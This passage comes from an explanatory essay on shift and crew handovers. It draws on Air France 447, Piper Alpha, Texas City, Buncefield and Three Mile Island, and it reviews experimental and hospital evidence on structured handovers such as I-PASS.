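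A better message would therefore have given the cause and told the crew to ignore the speeds, switch off the guidance bars, and hold a stated pitch and thrust. The copilots would then not have had to connect the fault to its procedure, a step that many other crews missed. It would also have removed the guidance bars, which at times indicated a climb. When the bars reappeared at 2:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, close to the aircraft's actual rate. They reappeared again four seconds before the continuous stall warning, with a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the flying copilot may have followed them and so come to distrust the warning.

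### The captain returns to a stalled aircraft

When the captain came back, the copilots told him they had lost control. The monitoring copilot said he didn't understand the situation and that they had "tried everything". Neither mentioned a stall, and nothing in the recording shows that either had recognized one.

The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, close to its altitude when the captain left. It had climbed to 38,000 feet since then and was now falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose about 15 degrees up and its engines near full power. Together, these facts point to a stall. But the captain had missed the events that led to it, and he would have had to question two frightened colleagues to learn what they were.

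Within seconds of his return, the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. The warning relies on sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. To prevent false alarms when the airflow is too weak for the sensors, the computers treat their readings as invalid if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The warning stopped because the stall was so deep that the measured speeds fell below this limit.

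This made the warning misleading. When the flying copilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose and the warning came back, and when he raised the nose, it could stop again. The BEA found that at least twice he reacted to the warning by pulling back. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, mixed with the altitude alert and the pilots' voices.

The copilots could have helped the captain most by telling him that the stall warning had been sounding for almost a minute while they held the nose up. They could have reported this without understanding it. But the report might not have saved the aircraft. The captain had probably heard the warning himself as he approached the cockpit, and he didn't mention it. At about 2:12, the air was meeting the wings at around 40 degrees. The BEA thinks that only an extremely determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could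 perhaps have recovered, and its report also calls the captain's return "doubtless already too late".

A late handoff can therefore meet the definition of context sufficiency even when the message is poor. If the best available information could no longer save the aircraft, the gap between the best possible outcome and the actual one is close to zero. For the captain's return, it is more useful to ask whether the monitoring copilot could have called him earlier. The copilot first tried 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one second before the continuous stall warning began.

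### Missing information, or startle and lost practice?

A rival explanation is that the copilots had enough information to keep flying but were too startled, and had too little practice, to use it. The BEA's simulation of the first 49 seconds after the disconnection supports this. If the flying copilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in pitch or altitude, so he needed only gentle corrections to keep the wings level. He pulled back within moments of the alarm, before anyone could have read a message about speed sensors.

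Correct information also did not change what the flying copilot did later. The left speed display was correct again after about half a minute, and all three displays agreed by 2:11:06, but he kept pulling the nose up. The monitoring copilot had enough working instruments to notice the climb and told him to descend. The BEA considered this instruction imprecise but sufficient in the short term.

Neither copilot had practised hand-flying or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude. Autopilots normally fly the cruise, so regular flights gave them no practice. Each had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speeds in the previous six months, but at low altitude and without the many messages the crew received on Flight 447. Their stall training had also been at low altitude, in sessions where they expected the warning. In cruise, increasing the angle of the wings to the air by only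 about 1.5 degrees is enough to trigger the stall warning. A message that is enough for a pilot who has felt how an A330 handles near that limit may not be enough for one who hasn't.

Startle affected other pilots too. In 2003, the crew of another A330, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM, lost their speed readings at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as it would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees, but they pushed it down hard when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

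The 13 earlier cases also show that poor information alone was not enough to cause an accident. Those crews had much the same messages and none used the procedure, yet their aircraft stayed within safe limits and, apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by about a thousand feet. Because all these flights ended safely, they can't show how often poor information would lead to an accident. Pilots of other aircraft had died after losing accurate speed readings. In 1974, a Boeing 727 crew with iced probes saw a very high speed on their instruments, took the stall warning for a sign of flying too fast, and tried to slow down. In 1996, false speeds and contradictory warnings confused the crew of a Boeing 757, who failed to recognize an approaching stall.

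Startle and poor handling explain the first few seconds on flight 447 better than they explain why neither copilot corrected the climb during the next forty. In that time the monitoring copilot was searching a screen that didn't explain what had gone wrong, an alarm was sounding, and the guidance bars at times indicated a climb. The BEA concluded that the failure to understand the situation and the breakdown of teamwork "fed on each other". Nobody can separate the two from the recordings, which don't show what these copilots would have done with a clear message. Such a message would have needed to arrive within seconds and state what to do, because the copilots had little capacity left to interpret it.

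### What the investigators asked for

Before the accident, Airbus and Air France had decided to replace the type of probe fitted to this aircraft. Air France replaced the probes on its first aircraft on May 30, 2009, two days before the crash. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had examined the icing incidents and chosen not to require the change. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities believed the risk was under control, partly because a procedure existed, but they had not noticed that crews repeatedly failed to use it.

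The BEA issued 41 safety recommendations. On displays, it asked EASA and the American FAA to consider requiring an instrument that shows pilots the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. It had also questioned whether guidance bars should reappear automatically after a fault, and said it might be useful for a stall warning to keep working at very low measured speeds.

The BEA recommended regular, compulsory training in hand-flying an aircraft near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It asked for exercises in every flight-control law, so that pilots would know which protections they had lost. Because simulator crews usually know what is coming, it also asked EASA to revise training so that pilots learn to work together after a real surprise. For the handoff before a captain's rest, it recommended stricter criteria for choosing the relief captain.

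The BEA also records that, after the accident, Air France changed its maintenance, equipment and crew training, and EASA worked on certification and new rules.

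## Shift changes in process plants: Piper Alpha, Texas City and Buncefield

The autopilot of flight 447 disconnected without notice, but a shift change in an oil refinery comes at a known hour, so the outgoing operators can prepare for it. But they have a lot to explain. A process plant, such as a refinery, a fuel depot or an offshore gas platform, has pumps, pipes and tanks spread over several decks or buildings, and repairing equipment or filling a tank often takes longer than one shift.

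Two kinds of record, shift logs and permits to work, connect one shift with the next. Operators write down what they have done in the log, which Plocher, Yin and colleagues describe in *Effective Shift Handover* as the mechanism that coordinates refinery work across shifts. A permit authorizes a crew to do a specific job on specific equipment, and it bars everyone else from starting a machine that the crew has taken apart. Piper Alpha, Texas City and Buncefield all had such records, and in each accident someone had written down a fact that the next shift needed, but in a place where that shift didn't look.

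### Piper Alpha: two permits for one pump

Piper Alpha was an oil platform in the North Sea. On the evening of July 6, 1988, an explosion started fires that destroyed it and killed 167 people. Little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers had survived, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, so Lord Cullen's public inquiry could only identify the most likely cause. It concluded that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate, a liquid that was mainly propane, had leaked within half a minute from a pipe that should have had a safety valve on it.

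Two pumps, A and B, pushed condensate into the main oil pipeline to the shore, one running while the other stood by. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, summarized the evidence about them shortly before Cullen's report came out. His firm had investigated the causes of the disaster for the Crown. On the morning of July 6, a crew took out a permit for maintenance on pump A. Since the pump would be idle, the platform's staff used the opportunity to recertify its relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high. The valve work apparently had a separate permit.

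Technicians removed the valve in the early afternoon. Normal practice was to close the open pipe with a blank flange, a metal plate fastened over the end. They recertified the valve but ran out of time to refit it, and their permit went back to the control room, apparently during the shift change. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* adds that the crew could have worked overtime to finish, but their supervisor suspended the permit until the next day and returned it without telling the operations staff the status of the job.

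The filing system made the suspended permit hard to find. The control room kept active permits in pigeonholes sorted by location. Pump A was on the 68-foot level and its relief valve was one deck higher, in Module C, so the two permits would normally have been in different pigeonholes even while both jobs were active. Suspended permits normally went to the Safety Office, where they were filed under the contractor's name. This arrangement works for a safety officer checking what a contractor has left unfinished, but a night operator who wants to know whether pump A can run needs everything connected with the pump in one place.

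About 10 to 15 minutes before the explosion, pump B stopped and condensate began to build up in the vessel that fed it. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that with neither pump running, the platform and two others would have had to shut down. A production supervisor came to the control room, took the permit for pump A and signed it off so that the pump could return to service. A maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. The pump's general overhaul had not started, so as far as they could tell from that permit, the pump was in one piece and needed only its electrical and process connections restored. The gap where the valve had been was not visible from beside the pump.

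| Question | The missing relief valve |
|---|---|
| What did the outgoing shift know? | The maintenance crew knew that the valve was off and that only a plate closed the pipe |
| What did the records contain? | A permit for the pump in the control room, and a suspended permit for the valve, normally in the Safety Office |
| What did the incoming shift believe? | Apparently, that pump A was complete and could run once someone reconnected it |
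| Which check would have exposed the gap? | Finding every active or suspended permit connected with pump A, or inspecting its pipework in Module C |

According to The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper, Cullen found that failings in the handover and the permit system had left the night shift operators unaware of the missing valve. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that Cullen treated the handover as one of many factors. Another was the flange, which the inquiry thought was unsecured. If it had been tight, it might have held, and the failure to tell the night shift about the valve would then have done no harm.

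Investigators also considered causes unrelated to the permits. In one, ice-like solids called hydrates blocked the pipework of pump B and burst its relief valve during a restart. Sylvester-Evans reports that the Crown considered this technically feasible, but it required a complicated chain of events and the survivors' evidence pointed against it.

### Texas City: one line in the logbook

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting part of a unit after a month of maintenance when an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The main source is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated.

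BP's guidelines described start-ups as especially hazardous. In 1996 Amoco, whose policies the refinery still used, analyzed 15 years of its data and found that incidents were ten times as likely during a start-up as in normal operation. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, gives a factor of five. Vendors' websites repeat a claim that 40 percent of incidents happen in the 5 percent of time that plants spend on start-up, shutdown and changeover. That would make an hour of such work almost 13 times as risky as any other hour, but the origin of the claim has not been established. The Amoco and Center for Chemical Process Safety figures cover only start-ups, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary shift change.

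The unit contained a 170-foot tower that separated raffinate, a flammable liquid, into a light and a heavy part. At 2:15 a.m. the night shift's lead operator began to fill the tower from a small control room near the equipment. The procedure called for a level reading of 50 percent, but operators usually went higher because the level had tended to drop in earlier start-ups. He stopped when the reading was 99 percent. The level transmitter covered only a five-foot band near the bottom of the tower, and the liquid had already risen past it, to about 13 feet. One alarm sounded during filling, but nobody noticed that a second, independent alarm had failed to sound.

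He then stopped the start-up so that the day shift could resume it. The written procedure assumed one continuous start-up and had no instructions for a pause. He hadn't used it or marked off the steps he had completed. He briefly described his work to his supervisor and to the night board operator, who had been running two other units from the central control room. He left the refinery shortly before 5:00 a.m., about an hour early.

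The entry in the central logbook was "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the name of the unit, and to "pack" equipment meant to fill it with liquid. Elsewhere in its report, the Chemical Safety Board quotes the entry as "Packed raff with raff." Neither version includes a level, the name of the equipment or what the next operator should do first.

The day board operator arrived at 6:06 and his predecessor left at 6:23. They talked face to face, but the night board operator hadn't filled the tower himself and could tell him little beyond what was in the logbook. The day operator concluded that only the tower contained liquid, when the heat exchangers and piping were also full. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late, at about 7:15, and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

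| Question | Liquid in the unit | Space in the storage tanks | The level transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the outgoing shift know? | The lead operator had filled the tower to a reading of 99 percent, and the connected equipment too | Night staff in the storage area knew that a heavy raffinate tank was filling up | Operators had reported it as inaccurate, and supervisors had postponed the repair |
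| What did the records contain? | One line about "some raff" and no completed steps | An entry in the storage area's own logbook | A supervisor's initials beside instrument checks that technicians had not finished |
| What did the incoming shift believe? | Only the tower contained liquid | The start-up could go ahead | The reading was correct |
| Which check would have exposed the gap? | A telephone call to the lead operator | A question to the shift director before starting | Finishing the instrument checks, or comparing the flow in with the flow out |

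The storage problem did reach a meeting of shift directors that morning. One of them told a second day-shift supervisor, who had no experience with the unit, that the unit couldn't start because the tanks were believed to be full. Nobody told the operators this, and the experienced supervisor told them to go ahead with the startup.

There was also a misunderstanding about where the products should go. The day lead operator gave the instructions by telephone and radio. He believed he had asked for the light raffinate to join the heavy raffinate on its way to storage. The board operator understood that no heavy raffinate should go to storage, and closed the valve through which it left the tower. Neither the logbook nor the procedure contained the instruction, so neither man could check his understanding against a written version.

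Liquid began to flow in again at 9:51 a.m., and for about three hours almost none flowed out. The level reading fell from 97 to 78 percent while the actual level rose to 158 feet. The board operator thought the fall was normal because, from experience, he expected the level to drop as liquid moved from the tower into the connected equipment. He would have had less reason to expect a drop if he had known that this equipment was already full. The vague log entry therefore made the false reading more believable, and the second alarm's silence seemed to confirm it.

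He could have found the error without the transmitter. About 20,000 barrels a day were flowing in, and his display showed about 4,100 flowing out, although the valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. Even by these figures, the unit was gaining more than 650 barrels an hour. But the two flows were on different screens, the control system didn't calculate the difference, and the procedure didn't explain how to.

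At 10:47 the experienced supervisor left because of a family emergency. This was another handoff of the same unfinished task, but nobody took over. The other supervisor was busy with a neighboring unit, and it was unclear who was in charge of the start-up. Just before 1:00 p.m. the operators got the heavy raffinate flowing out, but the heat had already expanded the liquid so much that it spilled over the top of the tower at 1:14. It escaped through the relief system, and the vapor exploded six minutes later.

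A fuller log entry might not have prevented this. The night lead operator didn't know the true level or that an alarm had failed, so he couldn't have reported either. The tower also held only about 13 feet of liquid when the shifts changed, and nearly all the excess came later. He probably would have helped most by leaving a copy of the procedure with his completed steps marked. The next operator would then have seen that the outlet valve still had to be set to automatic control so that heavy raffinate could flow to storage.

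The Chemical Safety Board found that BP had no policy at Texas City for communication between shifts. One of the site's training documents advised that each shift must clearly understand what earlier shifts had done, but managers didn't enforce it. BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had studied its own shift handovers and written a policy as a result, but Texas City doesn't appear to have learned from it.

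### Buncefield: a form for one pipeline out of three

Less than nine months later, a fuel tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London. The resulting vapor cloud exploded just after 6:00 a.m. on December 11, 2005, injuring more than 40 people. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was quiet. The COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazards in Britain, explained the underlying causes in *Buncefield*, a report published after the criminal trials had ended.

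Three pipelines supplied the depot. The supervisors on site controlled only the Finaline. Operators elsewhere controlled the other two, the UKOP lines, and the supervisors' screens didn't show whether these were running or how fast. On the night of the accident, large batches of unleaded petrol were arriving through both the Finaline and one of the UKOP lines, and the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. The Competent Authority traces this confusion to weaknesses in the handover and to overlapping windows on the screen that displayed the tank levels. The window for Tank 912, which overflowed, was at or near the back of the stack.

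The handover form had space for the Finaline only, so supervisors decided for themselves what, if anything, to record about the UKOP lines. The form also covered the situation at the end of a shift rather than what had happened during it. Supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes, unpaid, for the handover conversation. Wilkinson and Lardner (2013), in *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield*, put the usual length at about 10 minutes. Wilkinson, who had worked on the investigation, concluded that the supervisors had never agreed which information they must always pass on, and that when time was short they passed information on orally instead of writing it down.

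The misunderstanding also persisted from one shift to the next. The supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, so the person who handed over in the morning often took the job back in the evening. Wilkinson and Lardner note that if a supervisor gives his colleague a mistaken account, the colleague may repeat it to him 12 hours later, and neither has a reason to question it. On the Saturday before the explosion, one supervisor both gave and received a handover in such an exchange while covering two roles alone. Another handover before the explosion involved a supervisor who had worked independently for only six weeks.

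| Question | Which pipeline was filling which tank | The gauge on Tank 912 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the outgoing shift know? | Probably not enough, since the confusion had already persisted across earlier shifts | Some supervisors had seen it stick and had freed it |
| What did the records contain? | Fields for the Finaline, and occasional notes on the other two lines | Scattered entries in shift logs and contractors' service reports |
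| What did the incoming shift believe? | A mistaken match of pipelines and tanks | An alarm would sound before the tank was full |
| Which check would have exposed the gap? | Going through every filling tank on the screen together, and telephoning the pipeline's controllers | Comparing the displayed level with the level expected from the flow |

The gauge stopped registering the rising petrol at 3:05 a.m. Its three alarms depended on the same reading, so none of them could sound. Petrol was coming in at 550 cubic meters an hour, enough to fill about 9 percent of the tank every hour unless tanker lorries were drawing fuel from it at the same time. A supervisor who knew this rate could have suspected the gauge when the level didn't move, but the supervisors didn't know it. By 5:37 the tank was overflowing. Shortly before the explosion the rate rose to 900 cubic meters an hour, and nobody told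 the supervisors about that either.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors could sometimes free it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and at other times they called a contractor. The depot had an electronic log for defects, but none of the 14 failures was in it, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. According to *The Buncefield Incident* (2013), investigators had to reconstruct the history from shift logs, service reports and data from the gauging system. If the failures had been spread evenly among the eight supervisors, each would have seen fewer than two. Even if a supervisor always described his own shift honestly, his successor would not learn that the gauge failed about once a week.

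Tank 912 also had a separate switch that should have stopped the flow automatically when the level got too high. The switch had a test lever, and a padlock was needed to hold the lever in the working position after a test. The manufacturer didn't make this clear to the company that installed and maintained the switch. The installer's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. The handoff from manufacturer to installer included the padlock but not the reason for it, so the padlock looked optional.

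The Competent Authority names the failures of the gauge and the switch as the immediate causes. If either had worked, the tank would probably not have overflowed, even if the supervisors had been just as confused. Wilkinson and Lardner nevertheless think that the handovers contributed significantly to the accident. Because both devices had failed, only a supervisor who knew what was flowing into Tank 912 could have stopped the flow in time.

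### Preparation, exchange and cross-checking

HSE divides a good handover into three parts: the outgoing staff prepare what they will pass on, both sides meet to exchange the information that matters for the task, and the incoming staff cross-check that information as they take responsibility. The FAA's procedure for air traffic controllers has similar stages, plus a last review of the checklist by the outgoing controller.

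HSE wants the exchange to be face to face, in both speech and writing, with both people responsible for its success. It should take as long as it needs, and its content should be based on an analysis of what the incoming staff need to know. A form designed this way for Buncefield would have had fields for all three pipelines. Wilkinson and Lardner write that handing over a 12-hour shift typically takes up to 30 minutes, and that employers should pay for any extra time this requires or reward it in some other way. They think that both the checking stage and the preparation are neglected, and that preparation begins at the start of the shift.

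Some handovers need more care than others. In the list that Wilkinson and Lardner adapt from HSE, the risky ones are those that:

- follow a long absence from work;
- pass from experienced to inexperienced staff;
- take place while the process is disturbed;
- interrupt a maintenance job;
- occur while a safety system is out of use.

The handover on Piper Alpha interrupted a maintenance job. HSE notes that most of the accidents it attributes to failed handovers involved planned maintenance, and it advises employers to plan such work so that one shift can finish it. If the outgoing shift had finished the job with a few hours of overtime, it might not have needed to pass on the message about the valve.

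HSE also cites the Sellafield nuclear site in northwest England, where in 1983 workers accidentally discharged highly radioactive waste liquid from a tank into the sea. HSE attributes this to a failure of communication between shifts, which led to confusion about the tank's contents. HSE's account is one sentence long, so it supports the general warning better than any particular stage of the procedure.

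Wilkinson and Lardner found few original studies behind the recommendations, and the main one they name is Lardner's own unpublished master's thesis from 1992. Guidance for aviation, hospitals and space missions is largely based on the same work, so the agreement among these fields supports the recommendations less than it seems to. The three accidents show that handovers without preparation or checking can fail badly, but not how often such handovers go well. Wilkinson and Lardner still think companies need to apply the existing advice rather than wait for more research. HSE had published guidance on handovers since 1989, and 16 years later Buncefield's supervisors were still using a form that covered one pipeline.

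### Three Mile Island: a newcomer and an open valve

The cross-check assumes that the receiver can notice something the sender missed. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a common assumption that more independent checks are more likely to find errors. A popular example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, where a newly arrived supervisor is often credited with recognizing an open valve. The evidence for this is mixed.

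Shortly after 4:00 a.m., several pumps stopped and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed within seconds but stuck open, and cooling water poured out. A light in the control room had gone off, which meant only that the valve no longer had electrical power to hold it open, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The most direct sign of the fault was the drainpipe below the valve, which was far too hot. Because the operators knew that a small leak had been heating the pipe for some time, they thought the heat came from the leak and what they believed was the valve's brief opening.

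Brian Mehler, the supervisor of the next shift, told investigators from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that someone had called him at home at about 5:00 a.m. Bringing in a second supervisor was normal procedure after such a shutdown. He reached the plant at about 5:45. At 6:22 the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, which had lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes.

Edward Frederick, one of the operators on duty, testified that they closed the valve at the suggestion of a supervisor arriving for the next shift, which fits Mehler. But he also testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. The idea may also have come from Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer and asked in a telephone conference shortly after 6:00 whether the backup valve was shut. Someone went to find out and reported that it was. Rogers wasn't in the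 control room and hadn't spent two hours with the misleading light, so his question would also be an example of a fresh mind catching the error.

Bringing in someone new did not always lead to a quick correction. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and saw at once that the readings were strange, because he had never known the water level in that part of the system to be so high while the pressure was low. Yet the valve stayed open for more than an hour and a half after he arrived. Whoever prompted the operators to close it, the operators do not seem to have understood how much water the reactor had lost, because they took almost another hour to turn the emergency pumps back on at full flow to replace it.

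## Trials of structured handovers in laboratories and hospitals

Researchers can test a handover method by giving many people the same unfinished task and varying only the handover, or by changing how a hospital's doctors hand over and counting the errors that follow. A past accident such as the tank overflow at Buncefield can't be rerun with a better handover form to see whether it would still happen. Some of these studies measured only the message and what the receiver remembered of it, while others measured how the work or the patients fared afterwards.

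### Notes, recordings and conversation

In aircraft maintenance, as many as fifteen shifts may work on one problem, and they often communicate only through paperwork. In 1991 a commuter aircraft crashed in Texas, killing all 14 people on board, because mechanics had removed a row of fasteners from its tail the night before and nobody had put them back. In *Passing the Baton*, Parke, Hobbs and Kanki describe a NASA experiment that simulated this work and compared written notes with other ways of handing it over.

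Each participant worked on eight large bolts, each fitted with five to eight numbered nuts and washers. About a quarter of these parts had red paint on a hidden surface to represent corrosion. The participant had to remove a corroded part, look up its replacement in a 32-page manual, find the new part in a bin and set it aside for approval. Approval came only between shifts, so the next person had to fit the new part. A shift lasted ten minutes, with up to five more minutes for the handover.

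Fifty people recruited through job listings worked in ten groups of five. Each group had five rooms, each with its own bolts and handover method, and the members moved from room to room. At the end, the researchers counted the bolts that someone had worked on and left in the wrong state.

| Method of handover | Average number of bolts with errors, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Written notes only | 6.2 |
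| No message, only the way the parts lay on the bench | 4.8 |
| Notes and an audio recording | 4.0 |
| Notes and a video recording | 3.6 |
| Notes and a face-to-face conversation | 3.5 |

Notes alone led to significantly more errors than any of the three methods that added speech, even though the notes were longer. People who could only write produced about 390 words and drawings on average, compared with 243 to 265 under the other methods. The difference in errors between notes alone and no message at all was not statistically significant. That comparison may also be misleading, because the count included only bolts that someone had worked on, so a group that got less done would have had fewer chances to make errors.

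The recordings did almost as well as conversation, although receivers couldn't ask a recording questions. Parke and colleagues infer that speech helped through tone, gesture and other cues rather than through questions and answers. People may also be able to say more in five minutes than they can write. With only ten groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for conversation, and participants didn't make full use of conversation. Receivers asked 3.7 questions per handover, but senders asked only 1.0, so they rarely checked whether the receiver had understood. Participants found giving a handover easier than receiving one, and several said that receiving a bad one had taught them to give better ones.

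### A structured log at a refinery

In their refinery experiment, Plocher and colleagues changed the written log but kept the spoken handover. Twenty operators at the Engen refinery in Durban, South Africa, worked in pairs on a simulator. The first operator dealt with a power failure or a burst steam line, shut the unit down and handed over to the second, who had to restart it. Each pair did this twice, swapping roles. The first time, they used the refinery's ordinary log, which had general headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". The second time, the log had specific sub-headings from a checklist, and the operator had to note any that had nothing to report.

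| Measure | Ordinary log | Structured log |
|---|---|---|
| Expected items that the first operator wrote down | 57% | 76% |
| Items that the second operator recalled after the handover | 42% | 51% |
| Later questions that the second operator answered correctly | 49% | 56% |
| Length of the handover | 280 seconds | 324 seconds |

Only the improvement in the log itself was statistically significant. The improvements in recall and in answers did not meet even the lenient threshold that the researchers had chosen. The researchers suggest that newcomers might benefit more, since half of these operators had worked in operations for more than 20 years. Even with the structured log, receivers recalled only about half of the items. The experiment shows that a structured log is more complete, but not that it makes the plant safer, because the researchers did not report whether the restarts went better.

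The order of the two logs is another problem. The researchers always put the structured log second because they feared that operators would otherwise remember its headings when they used the ordinary log. So whoever wrote the structured log had just received a handover based on the ordinary one. If receiving a poor handover teaches people to give a better one, as some of NASA's participants said, part of the improvement may have come from that experience.

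The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, led by the equipment maker Honeywell, paid for the study, and Honeywell published it. Three of the five authors worked for Honeywell, which also supplied the simulator and the logbook software. The company had an interest in showing that better logs are worth having, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

### The I-PASS format

Hospitals have produced many more studies, because doctors and nurses hand over patients at every change of shift and hospitals can count what goes wrong afterwards. One common format is SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), which nurses use for handovers and to phone a doctor about an urgent problem. I-PASS is a longer format, designed for doctors in training who hand over a list of patients at the end of a shift. In this invented message, a day doctor hands over a six-year-old girl to the night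 doctor.

| Part of I-PASS | Example |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | She is stable, but she could get worse tonight |
| Patient summary | She came in this morning with an asthma attack, has been off oxygen since 3 p.m. and gets her inhaler every three hours |
| Action list | Examine her at 10 p.m. and read the X-ray report when it arrives |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If she needs the inhaler more often than every two hours, call intensive care |
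| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor restates this in his own words, including when he will call intensive care, and asks questions |

Ordinary hospital handovers often include the first three parts but rarely the last two. In the contingency plan, the day doctor tells the night doctor what he thinks might happen next, which is the third level of situation awareness, and how to respond. The night doctor then doesn't have to work out a response at 3 a.m. for a patient he has never met.

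The main test of I-PASS took place in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) covered 10,740 admissions, comparing six months before the hospitals introduced the programme with six months afterwards.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
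| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that an error had caused ("preventable adverse events") | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent, or 14 fewer cases of harm per 1,000 admissions. Handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one of the others they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, although chance could explain that. The hospital with the largest drop went from 54.0 to 29.8, and without it the overall reduction would have been about 17 percent. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third. Medication errors, which made up about half of the total, hardly changed, possibly because many are slips in writing or giving a prescription, which a better handover would not prevent.

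### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

The nine-hospital study had no comparison group that carried on as before. Other changes between the two periods, such as new software, another safety campaign or more experienced staff, could therefore have reduced the errors. People may also work more carefully when they know someone is studying them.

To address some of these possibilities, the researchers compared the same months of the year at each hospital, so that a group of new doctors or a winter wave of infections would not fall into only one period. The hospitals also started at three different times, which makes it less likely that a single outside event explains the result. Two doctors classified each suspected error without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. But the nurses who searched the records for suspected errors did know, and might have searched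 a little less hard after the change if they expected improvement.

Harm that did not involve an error stayed almost the same, which the researchers took as a sign that the programme had caused the improvement. This is good evidence against the explanation that later patients were less ill. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that another safety campaign caused the improvement, because such a campaign would also have reduced only preventable harm. It is also hard to explain why three hospitals had no significant reduction, since handovers improved at all nine.

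*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) then followed 32 hospitals that treated adults or children. The share of handovers that usually or always contained all five parts of I-PASS rose from 20 to 66 percent for spoken handovers and from 10 to 74 percent for written ones. Doctors in training reported 47 percent less harm from bad handovers. Major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per doctor per year, and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3.

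This larger study has a weaker measure of harm than the first. The researchers asked doctors each month how many of their patients had suffered because of a problematic handover, rather than searching the patients' records, and about 59 percent replied. These doctors had taken the training and knew what it was supposed to achieve. Eighty hospitals applied to take part, and the organizers chose 32. Six authors hold shares in a company that trains hospitals in handoffs. Starmer and colleagues state that they designed the study before the company existed and that statisticians with no connection to the company analyzed the data.

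### Trials with a comparison group

Shekelle, Motala and Lawson (2025) reviewed ten years of research on handovers within hospital units for *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a series of reports by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They found only two randomized trials of I-PASS, and neither showed a significant effect on patient outcomes.

In one of these trials, six children's intensive care units in Argentina switched to I-PASS at randomly assigned times. Handovers became more complete, but there were 60.4 cases of preventable harm per 1,000 patient-days both before and after the switch. The result is compatible with anything from a 26 percent reduction in harm to a 34 percent increase. The other trial covered eight intensive care units in two American teaching hospitals. Doctors there less often reported being unprepared because of a poor handover, but patients spent just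 as long in intensive care and on ventilators.

The benefit of structured handovers may be hard to detect in intensive care, because staff watch patients so closely that they may discover a missing fact before it does any harm. Length of stay is also a crude measure, because a handover error can be serious without keeping the patient in hospital for an extra day. The same difficulty affects a study of orthopedic surgery, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022). Eight of nine elements of the written handoffs were still better 18 months after the change, but readmissions and urinary infections had not changed significantly.

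AHRQ concludes that I-PASS "probably improves patient clinical outcomes" and rates its certainty as moderate. The rating would have been low based on the study designs alone, but the reviewers raised it, partly because there is a good theory of why the format should work and because similar practices had helped in other fields, such as air travel. The second reason deserves some caution, since errors by American air traffic controllers remained common just after one controller relieved another, despite repeated attempts to improve the briefing. AHRQ also notes that nearly all the evidence of better outcomes comes from the people who developed I-PASS.

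### Was it the format?

The nine hospitals introduced other changes along with the five-part format. Doctors attended a two-hour workshop on handovers and teamwork, practised in a one-hour role-play and could study a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback. The hospitals put up posters and built the format into their electronic records or word-processing templates. In the 32-hospital study, outside mentors also visited each site and held monthly calls about its results.

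Any of these could have reduced errors. A teamwork workshop might make a junior doctor more willing to call a senior one at night, even if nobody used the format. Feedback from a respected colleague might make people prepare more carefully. The studies introduced all these changes at once, so their results can't separate the effects.

An earlier study by the same researchers offers weak evidence that the exact format matters less than the other changes to handovers. In two wards of one children's hospital, errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions, a larger drop than in the nine-hospital study. The doctors used a different, eight-part format called SIGNOUT? and moved their handovers to a quiet room. Junior and senior doctors also began to hand over together instead of separately. But this was only one hospital, and its error rate was high to begin with, so the two studies don't provide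 a fair comparison of the formats.

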